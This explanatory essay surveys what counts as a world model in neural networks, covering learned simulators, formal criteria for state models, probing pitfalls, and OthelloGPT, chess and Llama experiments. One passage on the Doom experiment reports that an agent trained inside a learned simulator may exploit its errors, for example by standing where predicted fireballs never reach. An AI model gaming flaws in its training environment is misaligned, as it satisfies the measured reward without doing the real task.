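A network can estimate a hidden quantity, such as the mean of a list of numbers, without having what most people would call a model of the world. Researchers disagree about what more a world model requires. Some ask only for an accurate record of how things are now, while others also want the network to be able to work out what would happen if something changed.

### From Craik's small-scale model to learned simulators

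In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. It could then try several actions in the model and choose the best one before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of knowing, without having to try it, not to step in front of a moving train. Craik thought calculating machines could model events in the same way.

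At first, programmers wrote such models by hand. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a simulated table, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Handwritten models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn a model from data.

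Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a learned model for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards. Their agent played a car-racing game from images of the screen. A variational autoencoder compressed each image into a vector z of 32 numbers, and a recurrent network then predicted the next vector by computing

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

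Here aₜ is the agent's action and hₜ is the recurrent network's memory of the game so far. Because the action is an input, the network can predict what would follow from steering left or right in the same situation. It is a simulator because it represents the current state and computes how that state changes under different actions.

The two networks learned from 10,000 games of random actions, without any information about the score. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with 867 parameters to drive the car. When it received z alone, it averaged 632 over 100 random tracks. When it also received h, it averaged 906, above the 900 needed to solve the game.

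In a second game, based on Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs. This time the controller trained entirely on the simulator's predictions, and Ha and Schmidhuber then moved it to the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the risk that an agent trained this way learns to exploit the quirks of the network that simulates the game. If the simulator wrongly predicted that fireballs never reach one corner of the room, for example, the agent would learn to stand there.

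### Maps, orreries and causes

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, ranks models by the questions they can help answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell explains this ranking with models of the solar system.

| Model | A question it can help answer | A question it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Any question whose answer it stores | Any other question |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? |
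| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
| Gravitational simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Questions about anything it leaves out |

All of these are tools, so their value also depends on how much work the user has to do. Someone with a map of the planets still has to find them and compare their distances. Inside a neural network, later layers would have to do this work.

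Mitchell's own definition is near the top of the scale. It requires a world model to be compressed, to be usable as a simulation and to capture cause and effect. Mitchell contrasts this with a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The malignant lesions in its training data were more often photographed next to a ruler, so the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Cropping out the ruler could therefore change the network's classification even though the lesion was the same.

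A map of the planets is a state model, because it represents only how things are. An orrery falls between a state model and a simulator. It computes how the planets move, but it can't show what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

### A neuron that tracks opinions

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A threshold on the value of one unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together.

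Radford and colleagues also generated reviews from the network with the unit fixed at 1 or −1. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, complaints such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Whether this network has a world model depends on the definition. The sentiment neuron works like a very small map, since its value indicates whether the writer likes the product. But the network is not a simulator in Ha and Schmidhuber's sense. It receives no actions as input, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it could predict how a refund would change the writer's opinion.

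### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li and colleagues define the weaker notion, a state model, precisely enough to test. The table lists the parts of their definition and what each corresponds to in the review network.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The reviewers, including their emotions |
| α | Observation, the process that turns the world into data | Writing and collecting the reviews |
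| X | Input | The text of a review |
| f₁ | The first part of the network's computation | From the text to the activations |
| Z | Internal state | The activations of all the units |
| f₂ | The rest of the computation | From the activations to the prediction |
| Y | Output | The prediction of the next character |
| M | The proposed world model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | A simple description of the world | A person's quick judgement of the sentiment |
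| g | A simple map from Z to M | Reading the value of one unit |

Z contains the world model M if, for every state w of the world,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

Suppose a customer loves a new hammock. On the left-hand side, the customer writes a review, the network processes it, and a researcher reads the sentiment neuron. On the right-hand side, a person judges the customer's sentiment to be positive. M is a world model if the two sides approximately agree, and how closely they must agree depends on the purpose.

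Both g and φ₁ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the class might contain all linear probes or, as here, only readings of single units. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, because nobody has a formula for a reviewer's emotions. Li and colleagues accept any description that a person can readily understand, and admit that this criterion is vague.

A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input. Since g reads a single unit, the comparable function reads a single character of the review, which reveals very little about the writer's mood. By that standard, the network learned its model of sentiment. But this conclusion depends on how the input is represented. Radford and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that uses words and short phrases, which classified 91.9% of the film reviews correctly. If X were a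 list of phrase counts, and linear functions of it were allowed, the sentiment neuron would add almost nothing. However, that classifier needs a coefficient for every phrase, while the neuron needs only a threshold.

The input can also contain more than it seems to. A list of a pendulum's positions also contains its speed, because you can subtract each position from the next. Floris Takens proved more generally that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n variables. If a network receives such readings, finding the full state in its activations does not show that it learned anything. Li and colleagues raise the same worry about word counts, which already contain a rough map of the world.

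A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function could extract it from the output. If Radford and colleagues had trained their network to label reviews as positive or negative, it would have been no surprise to find sentiment inside it. Their network predicts characters instead. After "It arrived on Wednesda", the next letter is almost certainly "y" whether the writer is delighted or furious, so the prediction does not reveal the sentiment. (Other researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

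A world model is "causal" if the rest of the network's computation depends on it. In the strictest version, M alone determines the output. Li and colleagues think this is possible for small networks trained on artificial tasks but unlikely for something like ChatGPT. Sentiment clearly does not determine the next letter. The weaker version considers only one aspect of the output, A, which a function h extracts from Y. It requires a function φ₂ such that

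h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Here A is the sentiment of the text the network writes. The equation means that the value of the sentiment neuron alone is enough to predict whether that text will be positive or negative. Radford and colleagues' intervention supports this, although they printed random samples of the text and did not report a success rate. Li and colleagues mention a 2019 paper by Donnelly and Roegiest that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but find its results unclear.

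Finally, a world model is "local" if it works only for part of the world. The review network learned from product reviews, and its sentiment neuron also works on film reviews. On a standard collection of opinions from news articles, all 4,096 units combined were 88.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a rival method. The network's model of sentiment is probably local to reviews. Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more than local models in general-purpose systems.

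### Should a world model have to simulate actions?

None of these criteria requires a network to simulate anything. Li and colleagues deliberately left simulation out because they wanted a minimal definition that experimenters could apply with probes and interventions. Many disputes about language models are over whether they represent the state of the world at all, and a simulator needs such a representation to start from.

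They also look at how a network works internally, not just how well it performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Li and colleagues would not say that such a program has a model of the game.

The objection to their definition is that it leaves out the use that made world models interesting. Craik's organism tries out alternatives with its model, and a number that tracks a reviewer's mood can't be used that way. The definition is useful for deciding what a network represents, but "state model" describes the result better than "world model".

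A working simulator can fail this definition, so it is not simply a weaker version of Ha and Schmidhuber's. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines IRIS, a transformer that simulates Atari games. In one of these games, Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A linear probe on IRIS's activations accounted for 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, while a linear probe on the raw pixels did worse than always guessing the average, so this position counts as learned. The paddle's position does not count, because both probes accounted for 99.9% of its variation. The paddle slides along the bottom of the screen, so a weighted sum of the pixels there is enough to locate it.

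Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more. Shifts along many other directions would probably do the same, so this result does not show that the simulated ball moved to the intended place.

Liu and Chen (2026) devised a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent network, with a hidden state of 192 numbers, to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They changed the hidden state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to represent a different velocity for one object. The network then ran for 12 more steps without new observations, and its predictions were close enough to the path the new velocity would have produced to meet criteria set in advance. When Liu and Chen tried to change an object's position instead,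 the edits failed their tests of specificity. Researchers can therefore test for simulation directly, at least in a small network with a known environment.

### The triviality problem

If g could be any mapping, almost any network would contain almost any model. Suppose someone claims that four internal states of a network represent four towns along a road. They could assign each state to a different town in any order and call two states "neighbours" if their towns are neighbours. All 24 possible assignments match the map perfectly, because the match depends only on the network having four states.

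The mathematician Max Newman made this objection long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, responded to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that science can reveal only the structure of the world. As Votsis explains in *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman relied on a theorem of logic. For any collection of things, there are relations among its members with any structure you choose, as long as the collection has the right number of members for that structure. So if we can learn from science only that the world has a certain structure, we can learn only how many things there are.

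According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested one reply, which is to restrict Russell's claim to natural or causally significant relations. William Demopoulos objected that a theory can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. The obvious way to apply the reply to a neural network is to count only the relations that affect its output, which researchers can test for with interventions.

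Interventions alone do not solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers train a reversible function, the alignment map, to convert the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. They then replace the coordinates for that variable with their values from another input, convert everything back into activations and let the network continue. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, this counts as evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

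Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The theorem needs a few further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Some set of activations at each layer leads to each possible output.
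- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.

The activations at every layer then identify the input. A complicated enough map can use this information to rearrange the activations so that every swap has the predicted effect. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The map contains the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than a label for each input.

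They also found such maps in practice, using the task from Schiffman's second experiment, in which a model has to work out who received a drink from John. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With flexible alignment maps, the swaps had the predicted effect nearly 100% of the time in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to small trained models that cannot do the task.

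### How to rule out trivial models

The most common solution is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps worked well only after the model had learned the task, so the match depended on what it had learned. Linear functions also suit transformers because attention heads and feed-forward steps begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, which lets later layers easily read information that an earlier layer encoded linearly.

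But networks also encode some quantities along curves, which linear maps can miss. More complicated maps may find structure that isn't there, and nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Even some linear maps scored higher on the task than the network itself did, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

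Another safeguard is to test a probe when there is nothing to find. In a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe succeeds, it must be memorising. Li and colleagues suggest a variation that replaces the first part of the network with a random function. Zhang used both kinds of control on Breakout. For every property tested, the linear probes did worse than guessing the average, both with shuffled labels and with a network with random weights.

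Tests on new inputs also help. A flexible alignment map mostly failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data.

The sentiment neuron does well by these standards because its map is simple. Choosing one unit from 4,096 takes 12 yes-or-no decisions, and setting the threshold takes one number. That is far too little freedom to memorise the labels of thousands of film reviews. A linear probe on all 4,096 units, by contrast, can usually fit any labels for 4,097 reviews, so its accuracy is informative only on reviews that the researcher did not use to fit it.

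Interventions are still valuable if the researcher fixes a simple map before intervening. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps succeed. Hao and Linzen trained their probes only to tell singular from plural, yet intervening with those probes still changed BERT's verbs.

### Which vectors can contain a world model

Under Li and colleagues' criteria, the second part of the network receives only Z, so every path from the input to the output must pass through Z. This is easy to achieve in a recurrent network, because its running state holds everything it retains from the text so far.

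A single query vector in a transformer cannot be Z, because it affects only one head's attention weights at one position, while the other heads and the residual stream carry information past it. A single key or value is bypassed in the same way. Even all the queries, keys and values in one layer do not form a cut, because the layer adds its output to the residual stream, which still carries earlier information past the layer.

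The residual stream at all positions forms a cut if taken at a single layer, after the layer's output has been added. All later computation depends on the input only through those vectors. One position is usually not enough, because later attention heads can still move information from the others. The exception is the end of the last layer, where the network computes its prediction from the final position alone.

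The key-value cache can also be part of a cut. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the network is about to predict the eleventh. The first nine tokens can affect this prediction only through their keys and values, so the cache for those nine positions, together with the tenth token, cuts every path. The cache alone does not, because it leaves out the tenth token. The keys and values of a single layer don't cut every path either, because the earlier tokens also affect the prediction through those of the other layers.

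A cut across one layer separates early processing from late processing, while a cut through the cache separates the earlier text from what comes next. That makes the cache a natural place to look for a model of the story so far. The cache is also much larger. For the ten-token text, GPT-2 Small's residual stream at one layer has 7,680 numbers, while the cache for the first nine tokens has 165,888. A linear probe on the whole cache would have far more weights to fit, making a trivial match easier to find, so it would need stricter controls.

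The token embeddings of the whole text, together with information about word order, also form a cut, but whether they can contain a "learned" model depends on how the input is represented. Each token is commonly represented by a vector with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The embedding lookup then multiplies this vector by the embedding matrix, so any linear function of the embeddings is also a linear function of the input. Taken literally, the criteria then imply that a linear probe can never find a learned model in the embeddings. However, a linear function of this input can store any number for each token, because it has a separate coefficient for every token in the vocabulary. A comparison with random embeddings is fairer. Barenholtz's probes on Llama-2-7B's embeddings could roughly predict the locations of places they had not been fitted on, which a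 probe fitted to random embeddings could not do.

Z has to be a complete cut, but g can ignore most of it. A researcher may therefore find a world model by probing a single key, as long as Z is the whole cut that contains that key. But changing only that key may not change the output, because other parts of Z may contain the same information.

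## Othello: reading and changing a board the model never saw

Board games suit the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg because a program can compute the exact state of the board after every move. Most of this research uses Othello and a small transformer called OthelloGPT.

### The game and the training data

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs on the central squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

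Suppose black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but D5 does not appear in the record of the game, which is "C5, C6". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

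In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from records like this. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four. The network received no rules and no board, and its input did not indicate that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In the random games, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

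The moves determine the board exactly, so the board is not a latent variable in the strict sense. It is hidden only because it is not written out in the tokens.

After training on random games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained on championship games made illegal choices about 5% of the time. Memorisation can't explain the low error rate after training on random games, because the rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the possible games, from the training data.

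### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to tell from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This comparison is important because a flexible probe can compute part of the board state itself.

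To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe gave a different reading for one square, such as black instead of white on E6, and then let the network continue. They repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth upwards, because the next layer could otherwise restore the original disc.

If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N choices and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. Every illegal choice displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 is about six wrong moves per 100 positions.

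Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest evidence in the study because no record of moves leads to such a board, so the network could not have learned the right response from one.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict whether the disc was black or white.

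Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m × p = 1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and p, but it can't multiply one by the other. The values of (m, p) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for a black disc and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for a white disc, so any weighted sum of m and p has the same average for both colours.

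With the new labels, linear probes were 90.9% accurate after the first layer and 99.6% accurate after the seventh. Linear probes for black and white were never more than 75% accurate. Guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game is 61.8% accurate. The new labels suit the game because both players follow the same rules.

Editing the board became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction v for the desired state to the residual stream x at every layer:

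x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's colour reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. This largely answers the worry about flexible maps, because a linear probe fitted only to read the board could also be used to change the network's moves.

Researchers have also worked out part of how the model computes the board. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. First-layer heads pass on which squares have been played, and after that step a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Another set of directions in the model's activations encodes which discs the latest move flipped.

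### Hidden players and hidden rules

Chess gave similar results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict records of real games one character at a time. Linear probes could read the board from the network's activations, and editing this internal board changed the network's moves. The network also estimated the players' skill, which is a latent variable in the statistical sense because the moves are evidence of it but do not fully determine it. Adding a "skill" vector to the activations raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

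In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) added a latent variable to Othello by training one network on two games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the moves don't always identify the game. From the fifth layer on, linear probes could estimate the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy.

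Chawla and colleagues then edited the components that carry this estimate, using sequences that were still legal in both games. Pushing in one direction raised ordinary Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one game from 0.48 to 0.68, and pushing in the other lowered it to 0.01. But a probe trained on one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe. The network mostly uses the same format for both games' boards and computes separately which rules apply.

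### A bag of heuristics

None of this explains how the network works out the board from a list of moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. A neuron is one of the 2,048 numbers that a feed-forward step computes before shrinking its result back to 512 numbers. One neuron in the second layer roughly follows this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule sometimes fails because the colours of B4 and C4 also matter, and later layers correct the mistake.

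Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in the fifth to seventh layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares are almost never legal early in a game.

Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has learned only a collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it has also learned a compact algorithm. Their account would explain why a network with 25 million parameters still occasionally makes illegal moves, which a short program would never do.

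A year later, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to search for these rules. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer (45%), the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation. Replacing rule-like neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, but deleting the neurons reduced it sharply.

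In a finer test, Singh and colleagues deleted the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. Across the 48 squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in an average of 7.7% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move. Over half of the neurons in that layer remain unexplained. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not work like local rules.

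Readers who commented on Lin and colleagues' post replied that a transformer may have to rely on rules that are usually right. A conventional program replays the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. It can't build each board from the previous finished board either. Suppose the board is complete only after the sixth layer. Attention in the sixth layer can read only what the first five layers computed at earlier positions, so the finished board after move 29 isn't available when the sixth layer computes the board after move 30. The network has to work from partial results, and such rules are a reasonable way to do that.

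Another reader compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers in parallel. Each part performs a simple logical operation, and none looks like an algorithm for addition. If a short description could generate all the local rules, the rules together would be an algorithm. This is a good reply to the claim that local rules show a lack of structure. But the network has to learn a separate copy of each rule for each part of the board, and it may not learn them all correctly.

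### Other models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%, though two separate moves at the earlier rate would give less than 0.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game.

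Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. Even without matching pairs of activations, the method was up to 99% accurate. They regard this as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. The evidence is weaker in one respect, because models that have learned to predict the same legal moves may have similar final activations whether or not they represent the board.

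### From states to dynamics

A probe for the current state of the board does not test whether the network has learned the rules for changing it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examined what happens when a move breaks those rules, distinguishing between moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves legal only for the other player. The network itself rarely generates illegal moves, and 885 of 1,000 games it generated were legal throughout.

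Cao and colleagues took games of random legal moves, replaced single moves with illegal ones and trained linear probes on the sixth layer's activations at those moves. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Their accuracy was 78% when the task included identifying which kind of rule a move broke, compared with 25% for guessing.

A second method needed no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and compared this with the usual distance at that stage of the game. The activations tended to move less after an illegal move. An illegal move scored higher on this measure than a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure rose to about 75% with the best of eight sparse autoencoders. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a great deal, and Cao and colleagues left causal tests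 to future work.

They also compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move flipped a particular disc and the other left it alone. The probe's odds that the disc belonged to one player rather than the other differed by a factor of more than a million between the two moves. The network's representation of the board therefore changes with the move played, as a simulator's would. But the network recomputes the board from the full list of moves at each turn, and these experiments don't show that it works out the results of moves that haven't been played.

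Some evidence of that kind comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that receives the board directly. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the program represents the best future moves internally and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Do local rules compute the board or replace it?

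Heuristics and a world model are compatible explanations if the local rules compute the board and later layers use it to find legal moves. If the rules instead derive the legal moves directly from the list of moves, with the board as a by-product, they are competing explanations. Several observations can help tell which is the case.

When the board is edited, the network's moves follow the edited version, even if no legal game could produce it. This should not happen if the board is a by-product. Singh and colleagues' trees also fit the first possibility. They describe neurons in terms of the discs on the board, and they worked about as well when the researchers replaced the true board with the network's encoding of it. However, the trees also received the latest move, and comparing them with trees that receive only the full list of moves would be a more direct test.

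If the network uses the board to find legal moves, it should work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that it usually does so early in the game, but from about move 30 onwards it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. The result was similar when they required only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Even then, editing the board reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still used it.

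Another test is whether a network tracks squares that have no effect on the next move, which it would not need if it computed only the legal moves. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that linear probes could read these squares better than chance, but less accurately than squares that did affect the next move. The gap widened in deeper layers.

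They traced this to how training works. Encoding a square that is irrelevant to the next move can still improve later predictions, because later positions can read the information through attention. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for positions where a square matters tends to run at the other positions too.

This helps to explain the more sceptical conclusion that Vafa, Chang and colleagues reached in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave trained networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, to see how the networks generalised. The networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of treating each board as distinct. OthelloGPT represents the full board, but its training favours the parts that matter for the next move.

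There is also evidence that the model represents the squares in a common format, although the rules that compute the board may be local. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe from one vector per square, one vector per disc state and a shared table that combines them. They could recover the ordinary linear probes from its parameters. In Cao and colleagues' version, this probe was 99.2% accurate with about 57,000 parameters, while separate linear probes were 99.4% accurate with about 98,000.

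### Is the board learned, emergent and causal?

The board is only partly learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which requires that no equally simple function could extract it from the input. A linear function of the moves can show which squares are empty, because a disc never leaves the board. The colours count as learned because each move can flip discs in up to eight directions, depending on which discs are already there, and no linear function of the moves can compute the resulting colours in general.

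The board is also "emergent", since the output does not contain it. Many different boards have the same legal moves, so even an ideal prediction would not be enough to recover the full board. The squares that Rofin and colleagues studied are the clearest case, because the next prediction doesn't depend on them at all. The network also encodes these squares least reliably.

The interventions show that the represented board is "causal" in the weaker sense, because changing it changes which moves the network predicts. The stricter sense requires the represented board alone to determine the output. That is at least possible for the network trained on random games, where the ideal prediction depends only on the actual board and whose turn it is. But the late-game results suggest that some information about legal moves bypasses the represented board. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several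 layers before the predictions changed, perhaps because the network kept using information from earlier layers or compensated for the edit.

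## Places, times and described situations inside language models

OthelloGPT was trained only on game records, so its activations had little to represent besides the game. Models trained on ordinary text have processed descriptions of almost everything, and no program can compute the true state of whatever a web page describes. Researchers therefore test these models on subjects where the right answer is easy to check, such as the locations of cities, the dates of events and the layout of a few objects in a short description.

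### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of open models Meta released that year. They ran each name in six datasets through a model, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the name's latitude and longitude or its date. The table shows how much of the variation in location or date the probes accounted for on names not used for fitting. The results are for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

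| Dataset | Names | Example | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 91.1% |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 86.4% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 35.9% |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 83.5% |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | Stephen King's *It* | 88.5% |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | A report on the annual Hajj | 74.6% |

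More flexible probes were hardly any better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off, and was higher in larger models. Asking for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes less accurate.

A linear probe can predict where places are even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on, but no information about where these countries are. The probe can still place every town near the middle of its country by weighting each direction by the country's average latitude, in which case the geographic information is in the probe's weights rather than in the model.

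To test whether their probes relied on separate features for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted them without any places from one country and then used them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of predicted positions that were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 50%. The figure rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. In New York, when they left out one borough at a time, the figure was 43%, not much better than guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark call these results weak evidence, because the model could have separate features for larger regions as well as for countries.

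Another objection is that much of the map can be recovered without a language model. Barenholtz found a rough version for the same places in counts of neighbouring words. The names also contain clues to location, since about a quarter of those in the world dataset had a state or province attached, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how much the names give away. The method compares a probe's score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the whole input:

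share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If spelling alone explains 60% of the variation, for example, a probe that explains 90% has recovered three-quarters of the rest. For places in the world and in the US, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the probes' scores, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the variation that spelling left unexplained. The models therefore encode much more about where places are than can be predicted from the spelling of their names. They also do much better than Barenholtz's word vectors. For New York, Garg could not distinguish a map of the city from clues in the names.

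How the models use this information is less clear. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that tracked location or date, including one in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates or dates, which makes it less likely that the probes supplied the structure. But the interventions also targeted single neurons, so they did not test whether the model uses the map as a whole. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that the map is part of a fuller causal model of the world.

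### Objects in a described scene

A model can learn where Lisbon is during training, but it can only learn where a cup is in a described scene from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues built short scenes from 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. In one prompt, a cup is above a table and a book is to the left of the cup. They gave these scenes to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token before the full stop.

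Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the prompt states it and a probe could detect the word "above". The arrangement of the six directions is more informative. When Tehenan and colleagues reduced the vectors to their three main dimensions, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions. In a late layer, "left" was within 5 degrees of the reverse of "right", and "above" was about 12 degrees from the reverse of "below". The sum of "above" and "left" was within one degree of the vector for "diagonally above and left".

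In the full activation space, however, that last angle was 66 degrees. "In front" was 84 degrees from the reverse of "behind", so the two were barely opposites. The three-dimensional layout is only a small part of what these vectors encode.

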